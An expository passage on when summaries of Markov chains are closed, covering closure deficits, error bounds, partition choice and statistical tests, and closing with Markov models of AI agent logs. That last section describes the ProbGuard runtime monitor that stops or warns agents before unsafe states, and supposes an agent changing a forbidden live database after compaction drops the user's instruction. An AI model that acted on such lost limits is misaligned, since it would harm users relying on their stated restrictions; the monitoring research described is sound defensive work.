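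## How far a summary is from closed, and how to test it

Most summaries aren't exactly closed, so it is useful to measure how much accuracy a forecaster loses by treating one as closed. One measure averages this loss over the long run, and another takes the worst case over all full states. The two can differ greatly for the same summary.

### The closure deficit

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a certain outcome has 0, and a yes-or-no event with probability p has −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Write H(Y' | Y) for the average uncertainty about the next summary value Y' that remains when we know the present summary Y, and H(Y' | X) for the uncertainty that remains when we know the full state X. The closure deficit is

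H(Y' | Y) − H(Y' | X).

It is never negative, because anyone who knows the full state also knows the present summary. For "snow or not" in the Land of Oz, the long-run figures are:

| Known about today | Long-run share | Chance of snow tomorrow | Entropy in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snow | 2/5 | 1/2 | 1 |
| No snow | 3/5 | 1/3 | 0.918 |
| Rain | 2/5 | 1/4 | 0.811 |
| Nice | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 |

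The first two rows give an average uncertainty of 0.951 bits for someone who sees only the summary. Someone who sees the weather can split "no snow" into rain and nice, which lowers the average to 0.925 bits. The deficit is about 0.026 bits a day, or 2.6 bits over 100 days, so the forecaster who sees the weather typically gives the actual record of snow about six times as much probability as the one who sees only the summary.

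Geiger and Temmel prove that a zero deficit is equivalent to strong lumpability if the chain starts from its long-run distribution, can get from any state to any other, and doesn't cycle with a fixed period. This is the simplest case of their test for strong k-lumpability. The equivalence holds because the deficit is an average, over full states, of a measure of how far each state's probabilities p(x, B) differ from the average for its block. This measure is never negative and every state has a positive long-run share, so the deficit is zero only if every state's probabilities match its block's average, which is Kemeny and Snell's condition.

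A forecaster who remembers the summary's whole past has an uncertainty between H(Y' | X) and H(Y' | Y). Remembering the past can therefore reduce uncertainty by at most the closure deficit, and may reduce it by much less. For "snow or not", the whole past lowers the uncertainty from 0.951 bits to 0.949, a reduction of about 0.0018 bits, or 7% of the deficit. Removing the rest requires telling rain from nice weather.

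Remembering a summary's past may also recover none of the missing information. Geiger and Temmel calculate both entropies for a four-state example from Kemeny and Snell's book, which becomes the earlier three-state chain with steady hidden odds if we merge two states with identical rows. The present summary leaves 0.9061 bits of uncertainty and the full state leaves 0.5588, a deficit of 0.347 bits. Remembering the past doesn't reduce this deficit because the summary is exactly Markov in the long run.

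The deficit is an average, so it can be small even when the summary leaves out something important. Suppose a machine's display reads "normal", but one time in a thousand the machine has a fault that the display doesn't show. The fault always causes a breakdown at the next step, and nothing else causes breakdowns. You could predict every breakdown from the full state but none from the display, yet the deficit is only about 0.011 bits, less than half of the deficit for snow in Oz.

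### A worst-case error bound

Suppose a forecaster uses a small matrix of probabilities q(A, B) for moving from block A to block B. From a full state x in A, the true probabilities are p(x, B). We can measure the difference at x by the largest error in the probability of any set of blocks. For a two-valued summary, this is the error in the probability of either value. Let e be the largest difference over all full states.

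Now let d(t) be the error in the forecast distribution of the summary after t steps. The next step can add error in two ways. Even if the forecast had been right up to time t, applying the small matrix would introduce an error. That error is an average of the errors from individual states, so it is at most e. The forecast may also carry over an error of d(t), which the small matrix cannot enlarge because it only redistributes probability. This gives d(t + 1) ≤ d(t) + e. If we know the summary's starting value, d(0) = 0 and

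d(t) ≤ te.

In Oz, a forecaster who uses long-run averages gives snow a probability of 1/2 after a snowy day and 1/3 after a snowless one. The largest error comes after nice weather, when the true probability is 1/2, so e = 1/6. Here are the forecasts if the chain starts in nice weather and nobody looks at the record in between:

| Days ahead | True chance of snow | Forecast | Error | Bound te |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
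| 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.389 | 0.014 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.008 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.398 | 0.400 | 0.001 | 0.667 |

The bound is exact on the first day and far too high afterwards. From the sixth day it is at least 1, so it no longer restricts a probability.

One reason is that the effect of a chain's starting state tends to fade, which is called mixing. The forecaster's chance of snow is 1/2 after snow and 1/3 otherwise, a difference of 1/6, so each step reduces any earlier error to a sixth of its size. The inequality then becomes d(t + 1) ≤ d(t)/6 + 1/6, and the error never exceeds 0.2. In general, if the small matrix keeps at most a fraction c of an earlier error at each step, the total error stays below e/(1 − c).

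Even 0.2 is much larger than the actual errors after the first day, because both bounds assume that the chain is in the worst state every day. In Oz that state is nice weather, which never occurs two days in a row. The forecast is also too low after nice weather and too high after rain, and these errors cancel in the long run because rain is twice as common and its error is half as large.

The forecaster could reduce e to 1/8 by using 3/8, halfway between 1/4 and 1/2, as the chance of snow after a snowless day. But the long-run share of snowy days would then come out as 3/7 instead of 2/5. Minimising the worst one-step error doesn't necessarily give the best long-run forecasts.

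When a chain doesn't mix, errors can accumulate almost as fast as te. Suppose half of a factory's machines never fail, the other half fail with probability 1% a day, and the summary shows only whether a machine is working. Forecasting a 0.5% daily chance of failure for every working machine gives a one-day error of e = 0.005. For a machine that never fails, the forecast chance of failure within 20 days is 9.5%. The true chance is zero, so the error is 9.5 percentage points, close to the bound te of 10.

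### Michel and Siegle's bounds

*Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (Michel and Siegle, 2024) bounds the error in a forecast of the full state. The method runs a small chain, then spreads each block's probability over that block's states with fixed weights. The bound has two parts, an initial error from weights that don't match the true starting distribution and a dynamic error from using the small chain instead of the full one.

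If Q is the small matrix and U holds the weights, the dynamic error at each step comes from the difference between QU and UP. It is zero when they are equal, which is the Rogers and Pitman condition for steady odds inside blocks. Each block's error is the sum of the absolute differences in its row. The bound multiplies this error by the forecast probability of being in that block, so a badly modelled block that the system rarely visits adds little to the bound. Michel and Siegle, in *Markov Chain Aggregation with Error Bounds on Transient Distributions*, note that we need to calculate these block errors only once. The same approach works in continuous time, where the block errors become rates at which the total error can grow.

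For "snow or not" with long-run weights, the block errors are 1/9 for no snow and 1/6 for snow. The error is larger for snow even though the summary's forecast after a snowy day is exactly right. It arises because rain and nice weather are equally likely the day after snow, whereas the fixed weights make rain twice as likely as nice weather. The bound may therefore be too strict for someone who cares only about the summary, and it can be positive even when the summary is strongly lumpable.

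Michel and Siegle prove that the bound is tight for one step, meaning that for any small chain and weights with a positive dynamic error, some start produces an error equal to the bound. Over longer periods, the bound has the same weakness as te. In one of their examples, with three states in two blocks, the initial error is 0.34 and the dynamic error adds at most 0.07 per step. The actual error is about 0.10 after one step and 0.03 after 100. Their error measure can't exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative after about 24 steps.

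The one-step error doesn't limit the error in the long-run distribution either. In another three-state example, equal weights give exactly the right long-run distribution despite a one-step error of 0.25. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the one-step error is 0.344 and the long-run error is slightly larger, at 0.351.

### Nearly decomposable systems

In 1961, Herbert Simon and Albert Ando analysed systems they called nearly decomposable, whose states form groups with frequent moves inside each group and rare moves between groups. They argued that each group first settles down internally, almost independently of the others. After that, the balance between groups changes slowly while the proportions inside each group stay roughly constant, so a model that tracks only the balance between groups is nearly exact.

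Suppose someone wanders around two rooms connected by a door. States 1 and 2 are in the first room, states 3 and 4 are in the second, and states 2 and 3 are next to the door.

| Present state | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A forecaster who knows only the room uses the average chance of changing rooms, which is 0.01. The true chance is 0.02 next to the door and 0 away from it, so e = 0.01. After 50 steps the bound te is 0.5. The bound that accounts for mixing between the rooms, e/(1 − c), is also 0.5, because the small matrix keeps 98% of an earlier error at each step. But the real error never exceeds 0.01 from any starting state. After one step the person is about equally likely to be in either position in the room, so the rule is nearly right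 from then on. Neither bound accounts for this fast mixing inside the rooms.

An error of 0.01 is large relative to the forecast chance of changing rooms at the first step, because the true chance is either zero or twice that forecast. When a system is nearly decomposable, the summary accurately forecasts which group the system will be in, but the timing of an individual move can still depend heavily on the hidden state.

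The matrix has eigenvalues 1, 0.98, 0 and −0.02, and the two at or near 1 indicate two groups. The right eigenvector for 0.98 is approximately (1, 0.96, −0.96, −1). It is nearly constant on each room, so the summary nearly meets the eigenvector condition for closure. Its entries are positive for the first room and negative for the second, and Geiger describes methods that recover groups from such signs.

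### Choosing a partition

If we can choose the summary, minimising the deficit seems natural. Geiger and colleagues proposed fixing the number of blocks and looking for the partition with the smallest closure deficit. There are usually far too many partitions to check, so they replaced the problem with a version of the information bottleneck, a method for compressing one variable while keeping as much information as possible about another. Here the method compresses the present full state while keeping information about the next one. Their agglomerative algorithm builds blocks by repeatedly merging smaller ones.

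The deficit alone can pick a useless summary, however. The two-room chain has three partitions into blocks of equal size:

| Blocks | Closure deficit in bits | Information the present value gives about the next, in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 0.010 | 0.919 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | 0 | 0 |

The last summary records whether the person is next to a door. It is exactly closed, but its values are independent fair coin tosses. The summary that records which of the two rooms the person is in has the largest deficit of the three, but it is the only useful one.

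Other researchers choose the partition that maximises the information in the last column. Geiger reports that for nearly decomposable chains, a simplified version of this problem again leads to splitting states with an eigenvector. Using several past values instead of one produced more appropriate groups in a small example from natural language processing. But maximising this information doesn't ensure that the summary is nearly closed. A modeller can combine the two criteria, for instance by minimising the deficit among summaries that carry a required amount of information.

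Partition refinement also works with a tolerance. If all states in a block have outgoing probabilities within ε of each other, a rule that averages over the block has e no larger than ε. But with a tolerance, there may be no single coarsest partition. Suppose ε is 0.05 and three states move into some block with probabilities 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. We can group the middle state with either of the others, but we can't put all three together.

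Michel and Siegle use refinement with a tolerance ε on the probabilities flowing into states, as in exact lumpability. They prove that the one-step error is at most ε times the number of blocks, multiplied by the ratio of the largest block's size to the smallest's. In their experiments, this bound always seemed much larger than the actual one-step error. But they also construct cases where a small tolerance allows a large error. With 1,000 states in 500 pairs and a tolerance of 0.001, the one-step error can be 0.25, because small differences across many pairs add up.

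They report that the refinement algorithm performed well in experiments. Another method, which looks for states with proportional incoming probabilities, did well on chains that nearly had that structure. Trying to minimise the error bound directly, by adjusting the small matrix and the weights in turn, worked less well. Finding the best partition exactly would generally take longer than calculating the full chain's distribution, so these shortcuts are worthwhile only if they run quickly or the modeller will reuse the result.

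### Testing whether earlier values help

So far we have assumed that we know the transition matrix. If we have only a record of the summary, we can test whether earlier values help predict the next value once the present value is known. The simplest test takes all the times when the summary had a particular value, groups them by the previous value, and compares the proportions of next values across the groups. If the summary is Markov, these proportions should differ only by chance. A chi-squared test compares the observed counts with those expected under this assumption to check whether the differences are larger than chance would explain.

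In Oz, the chance of snow after a snowless day is 0.375 if the day before was snowy and 0.3125 if it wasn't. An analyst needs about 3,400 days of records, or more than nine years, for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, and has only about a 15% chance with one year of records. Failing to find a difference in a short record is therefore only weak evidence that the summary is Markov.

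The problem gets worse with more values and longer histories. A summary with 20 possible values has 8,000 different histories of length three, and a forecaster has to estimate 19 free probabilities for each. Many histories will be rare or absent from the record. Small samples can also make earlier values seem informative when they aren't, because a model that uses more of the past always fits its training data at least as well. With 20 values and 100,000 steps, adding one earlier value will typically appear to give about 0.05 bits of information even if the summary is exactly Markov, which is twice the whole closure deficit for snow in Oz.

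Analysts can guard against this by fitting both models on one part of the record and comparing their forecasts on another. They can also replace the full history with a few features, such as the number of days since the last snow. They then need far less data, but the test will miss any dependence the features don't capture.

A positive result doesn't always mean that lumping has dropped an important distinction. Suppose the chance of nice weather after a bad day in Oz were 1/4 in summer and 1/8 in winter. The summary "nice or not" would still be closed within each season. But in a record that combined both seasons, earlier values would help predict the next one because they give clues about the season. Combining records from machines that follow different rules can produce the same effect.

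### What a record of the summary cannot show

Even an unlimited record of the summary cannot establish strong lumpability. The three-state chain with steady hidden odds moves from {1} to {2, 3} with probability 3/4 and back with probability 7/12. An ordinary two-state chain with those probabilities produces records with exactly the same statistics, so no test that uses only the records can distinguish the two chains. Yet the deficit is 0 for the two-state chain, where the summary is the full state, and 0.347 bits for the three-state chain.

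Such a record can at most support the claim that the summary is Markov under the conditions in which it was recorded, which is weak lumpability. Any improvement in prediction from using the past gives a lower limit on the deficit, but the record gives no useful upper limit. For instance, a series of fair coin tosses might come from a real coin or from a machine that reads them from a stored list. The machine's full state includes the list and the current position in it, which together determine every toss, so the deficit is the full 1 bit.

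Data on the full state can settle whether the summary is closed. In Oz, an analyst with records of the actual weather can compare how often snow follows rain with how often it follows nice weather. About 220 days of records give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with 3,400 days for the summary alone. By Geiger and Temmel's theorem, the analyst doesn't need to vary the starting conditions if the full state is visible, but each state must appear in the record often enough to estimate its transition probabilities.

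If the full state is too large to record, the analyst can measure one more variable and check whether it improves the forecast. An improvement proves that the summary isn't strongly lumpable. If the forecast doesn't improve, other hidden variables might still matter.

The other option is to start the system in different states within the same block. For instance, the three-state chain's 7/12 rule fails if the chain starts in state 2, which never leads to state 1. If the rule were right, five such starts would have only about a 1% chance of producing no move to state 1. An undisturbed record of the summary could never have shown this failure. But the analyst has to choose starts that change the odds of being in each state within the block, because starts drawn at random from the long-run distribution would agree with the 7/12 rule however many times the analyst repeated them.

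## Closed dynamics and useful prediction are different things

Closure guarantees that a summary's present value is enough to predict its next value. A forecaster may instead want to predict some other quantity, or to work out afterwards what the full system did. A summary can be good for one of these purposes and useless for the others, as three summaries of the counter that runs from 0 to 5 show:

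| Summary | Determines its own next value | Settles whether the next number is 0 | Record eventually reveals the number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every state in one block | Yes | No | No |
| Odd or even | Yes | No | No |
| 5 or not | No | Yes | Yes |

A summary that puts every state in one block is closed, because its value never changes, but it gives no information about the system. "Odd or even" is also closed, but it doesn't always determine whether the next number is 0, because an odd number could be 1, 3 or 5, and only 5 leads to 0. "5 or not" always determines whether the next number is 0, but it isn't closed, because among the numbers that aren't 5, only 4 leads to 5. Even so, once a 5 appears in the record, the observer can work out the number at all other steps.

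### Predicting something other than the summary

Inoue Shizusawa (2026), in *Exact Minimum Field Partition for One-Step Prediction*, separates closure from prediction of a chosen target in a deterministic simulation of five simple rule-following agents. In each round, every agent takes one of two actions, and the agents in the minority win. Winners keep their action and gain influence over the others. Losers lose influence and change strategy, either from following the agents who influence them most to opposing them, or the reverse. They usually use the new strategy to choose their next action.

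The full state consists of the actions, the strategies and a table of influence weights called the field. Inoue Shizusawa combined four initial fields with every possible set of actions and strategies to get 4,096 starting points, and ran each until a full state recurred. The runs contain 56,536 transitions and 2,562 different fields.

The summary that keeps the actions and the field but drops the strategies takes 11,202 different values in these runs. Every value determines the next field, because the actions determine who wins and winning determines how influence changes. But only 8,390 of the values, or 75%, determine the summary's own next value, because the losers' next actions can depend on their strategies. An observer who learns the actions in every round could therefore keep predicting the next field indefinitely, while one who also has to predict the actions may be unable to predict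 more than one step ahead.

Inoue Shizusawa then calculated how many fields this summary could merge while still determining the next field exactly. Two fields conflict, and must stay separate, if the same actions lead them to different next fields. Finding the fewest classes is therefore a graph-colouring problem in which conflicting fields need different colours, and the minimum is 692. An explicit colouring proves that 692 are enough. For the lower bound, the 1,239 fields that occur when all five agents choose one particular action lead to 625 different next fields, so at least 625 classes are needed. Conflicts under other actions require 67 more.

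Natural features of the field didn't give such a compression. Inoue Shizusawa tried all 511 combinations of nine features, including each agent's total influence on the others, and none merged any fields while keeping the prediction exact. The total influences came close, since together with the actions they determined the next field in 99.5% of the cases they distinguished.

The number 692 depends heavily on which fields occur with which actions. Any two fields differ in at least one agent's influence, and that difference would carry over to the next field in any round the agent won. If every field occurred with every set of actions, no two fields could share a class. In these runs, the average field occurs with only about four of the 32 possible sets of actions. The compression is therefore exact when the model runs on its own from these starting points, but it could fail if an experimenter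 set the agents' actions by hand.

A closed summary can also give the wrong answer to a question about the full system. *Renormalized Cellular Intelligence* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two agents must judge whether two hidden numbers have the same sign. Each agent has a noisy measurement of one number. Without communication, each can only guess and is right half the time. If they share their measurements, each can estimate both signs and is right up to 62.5% of the time.

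The pair can be summarised by the average of their states. This average stays constant whether or not the agents communicate, so the summary is exactly closed in both cases. But the average combines both measurements even if the agents never shared them. A decision based on it is right equally often with and without communication, so the reduced model does not capture the benefit of communication.

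Wu and colleagues reduced five trained networks of locally communicating cells from eight variables per cell to five. On average across the networks, the benefit of communication stayed above the minimum they had set in advance, but the reduced dynamics failed their test for approximate closure.

### Recovering the full path

Geiger and Temmel study how much of the full system's path an observer can reconstruct from a record of the summary. They use the entropy rate, the average number of bits per step needed to encode a process. The full chain's entropy rate minus the summary's is the rate at which the record loses information about the path.

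Their theorem covers chains that can get from any state to any other and don't cycle with a fixed period. The loss rate is positive exactly when two different paths can start in the same state, pass through the same sequence of blocks and end in the same state. For "nice or not" in the Land of Oz, the paths nice–rain–rain and nice–snow–rain do this. After the paths rejoin, later states can't reveal which one the chain took. Such splits recur as the chain runs, so the lost information grows in proportion to the length of the record.

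If no two paths can split and rejoin in this way, the total uncertainty about the path never exceeds 2 log₂(N − M + 1) bits for N states in M blocks, however long the record gets. There is no intermediate case in which the uncertainty keeps growing but more slowly than the record.

When every transition is possible, any summary that merges states loses information at a steady rate. From any starting state, the chain can move to either of two states in the same block, and then from either one to the same final state, so the paths split and rejoin.

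Closure is a poor guide to how much an observer can recover from a summary. The full weather in Oz has an entropy rate of 1.4 bits a day. The summary "nice or not" is closed and has a rate of about 0.65 bits, so it loses 0.75 bits a day. "Snow or not" isn't closed, but its rate is about 0.95 bits, so it loses only 0.45.

A summary can have a loss rate of zero even when no fixed number of past values is enough to predict it. In the earlier chain with b1 and b2, the block before a run of B's shows which of the two states the chain is in, so a record that begins in A or C determines the whole path.

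Geiger and Temmel warn that a zero loss rate doesn't guarantee full recovery. Suppose a machine displays fair coin tosses and has a hidden switch that flips every time the coin lands heads. An observer can tell from the display when the switch flipped but not which position it started in, so their uncertainty about the path is 1 bit, whether after ten tosses or ten million. The display is exactly closed, and almost everything about the path can be recovered from it, but it doesn't help predict the switch's position.

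The test for recovery also requires different knowledge from the test for closure. Closure generally depends on exact equalities between probabilities, whereas whether the loss rate is zero or positive depends only on which transitions are possible. An analyst who knows the possible transitions can therefore tell whether the loss rate is zero without estimating any probabilities.

### Informational, causal and computational closure

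Rosas and colleagues define closure more broadly, letting a forecaster use the summary's whole past. A summary is informationally closed if the full system's past gives no better forecast of the summary's future than the summary's own past does. The chain with b1 and b2 passes this test because its past reveals the full state. "Snow or not" fails because its past doesn't reveal whether a snowless day was rainy or nice.

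Causal closure compares the two sets of causal states mentioned earlier, one judged from the full system's past and the other from the summary's own past. A summary is causally closed if the two sets match one to one. The summaries from earlier sections give these numbers of states:

| Summary | Judged from the full past | Judged from the summary's own past |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Nice or not" | 2 | 2 |
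| The chain with b1 and b2 | 4 | 4 |
| The three-state chain with steady hidden odds | 3 | 2 |
| "Snow or not" | 3 | Infinitely many |

The summary's own past gives fewer states when it contains no evidence about a hidden distinction, and more states when it contains partial evidence of varying strength.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. The states defined from the full system's past are the coarsest grouping that keeps everything useful for predicting the summary. If the summary's own past predicts its future equally well, the causal states defined from that past keep the same information. They are also as coarse as possible, so the two groupings must be the same.

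Rosas and colleagues point out that these causal states, despite their name, support claims about interventions only if the model covers the full system, so that its probabilities would still hold when someone intervenes. Otherwise, they describe only predictive relationships.

Computational closure requires each causal state of the full system, defined by predictions of the full system's own future, to correspond to just one causal state of the summary. A modeller can then build the smallest exact model of the summary by merging states in the smallest exact model of the full system.

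For a summary of the present state, informational closure implies computational closure, but the reverse doesn't hold. The three-state chain is computationally closed when it starts from its long-run distribution, because merging its two hidden states gives the summary's own Markov chain. It isn't informationally closed, because knowing the hidden state would improve the forecast.

The difference corresponds to the difference between strong and weak lumpability. Rosas and colleagues show that a strongly lumpable grouping of the full system's causal states gives an informationally and causally closed summary. A weakly lumpable grouping guarantees only computational closure, which a change in the starting distribution can break.

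One case study is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory. Each of its n neurons has the value +1 (on) or −1 (off), and the network stores patterns of activity in the strengths of its connections. The present value of neuron i is xᵢ, and its value in pattern m is pᵢ(m). For each pattern, the summary contains the overlap z(m), which is the average of pᵢ(m)xᵢ over all neurons. The overlap is 1 when the present activity matches the pattern exactly and −1 when every neuron has the opposite value.

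The connection between neurons i and j has strength (1/n) Σ pᵢ(m)pⱼ(m), with the sum taken over the patterns. Multiplying by xᵢ and adding up over all neurons i gives the total input to neuron j:

hⱼ = Σ pⱼ(m) z(m).

The input to neuron j depends on the present activity only through the overlaps, and it sets the probability that the neuron is on at the next step. Because the neurons update independently, the overlaps predict the next state as well as the full present state would. For example, if the network stores one pattern and 80% of the neurons match it, the overlap is 0.6. At a moderate noise level, each neuron will then match the pattern at the next step with probability 0.92, regardless of which 20% are wrong now.

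Rosas and colleagues conclude that the network retrieves memories at the level of patterns, independently of the details of individual neurons. But an observer can't recover those details from the overlaps. With noise, every transition is possible, so the record of overlaps loses information about the neurons at a steady rate.

The exact result also relies on each neuron having a connection to itself. Many versions of the model omit these connections, so a neuron's input depends slightly on its own present value. With three or more stored patterns, the overlaps then generally have only approximately closed dynamics.

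### Closure under action

The conditions so far describe a system that runs undisturbed. Someone who plans to act on the system needs Kemeny and Snell's condition to hold under every available action.

Suppose the ruler of Oz acquires a machine that raises the chance of nice weather after rain from 1/4 to 1/2 but has no effect after snow. With the machine off, "nice or not" is closed as before. With it on, someone who hears "not nice" can't predict the chance of nice weather the next day without knowing whether it rained or snowed. No one could have learned this from earlier records, even complete records of the actual weather.

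Rosas and colleagues argue that setting a causally closed summary gives as much control over the summary's future as setting the full state would. This is true for actions that only move the system to a new state, but an action that changes the transition probabilities, as the machine does, has to pass the test separately.

Aryan (2026), in *AID*, gives a sufficient condition for an exact reduction under action and applies it to the computer systems that run AI models. The condition requires the summary to predict the quality of service as well as its own next value. For every full state and permitted action, the present summary and the action must determine the joint probabilities of the next summary value and the service delivered now.

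If this condition holds, any two full states with the same summary have the same probabilities for all later summaries and service, under any decision rule that uses only the history of summaries and service. The proof goes one step at a time. Given the same history, the rule chooses each action with the same probability, and the condition then implies that the next summary and service have the same probabilities. The result doesn't cover rules that also use the full state, because they might choose different actions in the two states.

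The condition applies to every permitted action, including those that never appear in the data, so it is stricter than accurate forecasting under current practice. AI systems often cache text they have already processed, to avoid repeating the work when a new request begins with the same text. Suppose the operators record only how full the cache is. Two equally full caches can contain different text, so the text a request needs may be in one and not the other.

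Aryan proves a lower limit on the resulting error. If the available record cannot distinguish two possibilities, and the probability of an outcome after some action differs by γ between them, then any single forecast of that probability is off by at least γ/2 in one of them. In the cache example γ is 1, so a forecast of the chance of finding the text must be off by at least 0.5 for one of the caches.

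A log can hide this problem. If the system always sent each request to a machine that already held its text, the operators could predict success every time without knowing what was in any cache. Their forecasts could fail as soon as they changed how they assigned requests. Testing on a held-back part of the same log wouldn't reveal the weakness, so Aryan recommends testing with actions and workloads absent from the training data. The propositions apply established principles, and Aryan doesn't test them on a real facility.

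### What remains relevant far away

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, bases his account of abstraction on distance instead of closure. In this account, a good abstraction of part of a system keeps the information relevant to things far away and drops the rest. "Far away" can mean distant in space or time, or separated by many intermediate variables. For instance, a gear's rotation affects distant parts of a machine, while the effects of its atoms' vibrations get lost in noise along the way.

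Which quantities matter for a prediction depends on how far ahead it is. In the two-room chain from the previous section, a person who starts in the first room has a 69% chance of being there 50 steps later if they started away from the door, and a 68% chance if they started next to it. For someone who starts in the second room, the chance of being in the first room is 31% or 32%, again depending on where in the room they started. So knowing the starting room gives nearly all the information about the starting state that is still relevant after 50 steps, even though the room isn't a closed summary.

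After 500 steps, even the starting room makes almost no difference. Wentworth argues that as the distance grows without limit, the only information that survives is what the intermediate steps conserve perfectly. Rosas and colleagues show that conserved quantities are also informationally closed. In one of their examples, each cell in a ring has the value 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Each 1 counts towards three cells, so whether the total number of 1s is odd or even never changes.

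The Oz chain conserves no information about its starting state, so in the limit its only abstraction is a constant. Wentworth's account is more informative about such systems at intermediate distances, but using it there requires choosing a distance.

### Whether closure makes a level real

Rosas and colleagues compare causally closed summaries to software. When a program adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers, not on the details of the electrons in the transistors. They propose treating any causally closed level of a natural system as software in this sense. A stronger claim is that closure makes a higher level of description real, not just convenient.

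The best argument for this claim is that exact closure doesn't depend on anyone's interests. The system and the summary alone determine whether the summary is closed. If it is, anyone can simulate it without the lower-level details and predict its future values as well as someone who knows those details.

Closure admits too many levels, including constants and series of independent coin tosses. Rosas and colleagues deal with these cases by comparing the causal states of different summaries. Constants and independent noise have a single causal state, so they count as trivial, and two copies of the same process count as one level. But a summary can pass this test and still be irrelevant to anything people want to know.

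Requiring exact closure also excludes too much. If the balls in the urn model differed slightly in how easily they moved, the number of balls in the first urn would no longer be closed, but it would be strange to say that it was no longer a real feature of the urn. Temperatures and unemployment rates aren't exactly closed either, and scientists use them because they predict particular quantities well enough over the periods that matter. Wu and colleagues similarly describe the units of a reduced model as relative to the task.

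Requiring only approximate closure is more plausible than requiring exact closure, and it helps explain why some summaries serve so many purposes. A forecaster can apply one rule repeatedly and use the results to answer many different questions. But how large an error is acceptable, over how many steps and under which actions, depends on the purpose. In the two-room chain, for instance, the same small error hardly matters for predicting which room the person will be in, but matters much more for predicting when they will leave.

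Exact closure is therefore a good reason to treat a level of description as self-contained, but its absence doesn't justify calling the level unreal.

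## Markov models fitted to the logs of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads some text and writes its next step, often a command such as opening a file or searching the web. The software carries out the command, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. Several research groups have fitted Markov chains to logs of these steps, with each step reduced to a label, hoping to predict failures or unsafe actions. The reliability of these predictions depends on how close the labels are to being closed, meaning that the current label alone determines the probabilities of the next one.

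### What the full state contains

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights, which normally stay fixed while the agent works. The text the model can read at a given step, called its context window, usually includes the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the results of its commands. The weights and the context together determine the probabilities of what the model writes next, however the agent reached that point.

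The full state of an agent consists of its weights, its context, any stored files and memory, and its environment. Weights and context alone are not enough, because the agent may later reopen notes or files it has saved, and it acts on an environment of databases, websites and people. If a colleague deletes a file the agent will need, the agent's future changes even though its weights and context are still the same.

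A log label such as "editing a file" is a summary of this state. It doesn't record which file the agent is editing, what the user asked for or what the agent has read. All the full states that fit the label form one block. The self-published article *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) shows how much such labels leave out. Its rules take the name of the command from each message, or a general category if there is no command. In one example, they reduce a coding agent's run of 47 messages and thousands of words to 11 labels, such as "search", "edit" and "submit".

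These labels predict one another fairly well. Across twelve public datasets, a model with about one state per label reduced the average uncertainty about the next label from 2.44 bits to 0.93. But whether the model could reproduce a run was almost unrelated to whether the run had succeeded, because failed runs contain the same kinds of moves as successful ones. Predicting failure required more detail, such as how often a run visited each state, how long its messages were and how many errors occurred.

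Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, study groupings of an agent's configurations, meaning its control state and memory contents. They call a grouping exact if all the configurations in a group allow the same moves into the same groups. If the agent's lasting memory has a fixed limit, a finite machine can then generate exactly the possible sequences of observations and actions. But two configurations could share a group even if the agent would delete a database with probability 0.001 in one and 0.5 in the other, which would violate Kemeny and Snell's condition. Such a grouping can show that a sequence of actions is impossible, but not how likely a possible one is.

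### Compaction

A long task can exceed the maximum length of a model's context window. Many agent programs handle this by having the model summarize its work so far. The agent then continues from the summary, without the older messages. Developers call this compaction.

When an analyst labels a step "editing a file", the agent still has everything the label leaves out, and any of it can affect the next step. Compaction, by contrast, replaces the old context in the agent's full state with a written summary. Whatever the summary leaves out can no longer affect the agent unless it survives in a stored file or in the environment. Two agents with different histories but the same new context, files and environment therefore have the same future probabilities.

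Suppose a user tells an agent at the start of a long task not to touch the live database, and the summary written at compaction omits this. The log may show "editing a file" both before and after compaction, but the chance that the agent will change the database may have risen sharply. Someone with the old messages knows about the instruction, but needs to see the new context to know that the agent no longer has it.

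The full state therefore remains Markov under compaction. Compaction is one more random step, in which the model writes one of many possible summaries. The agent may still behave differently than it would have with its old context, depending on what the summary kept.

### ProbGuard

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *PROBGUARD*, describe a monitor that tries to warn of unsafe behaviour before it happens. One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. ProbGuard works in four steps:

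1. Someone who knows the domain chooses yes-or-no features, here whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination of answers is a symbolic state, and the combination that breaks the rule is unsafe.
2. The system records runs and counts the moves between symbolic states. In the example, 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, in the kitchen" turned the stove on, which gives a probability of about 17%. ProbGuard can also add 1 to the count of every move that the domain allows, so that a move isn't treated as impossible just because it is missing from the record.
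3. It calculates the probability h(i) of ever reaching the unsafe state from each state i. This is 1 at the unsafe state and 0 wherever the unsafe state is out of reach. Elsewhere it satisfies h(i) = Σ P(i, j) h(j), where P(i, j) is the estimated probability of moving from i to j.
4. While the agent runs, the monitor looks up its current symbolic state and intervenes if the probability of staying safe, 1 − h(i), is below a threshold θ.

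Some rules have deadlines. For instance, a car must start moving within ten seconds of a green light if nothing is in its way. ProbGuard handles such rules by adding a countdown to the state. The enlarged state contains all the history needed to check the rule, but it may omit history that affects how the car drives.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks, with an agent that used the language model GPT-4o-mini. They fitted each chain to 30 runs. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

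| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe | Task completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
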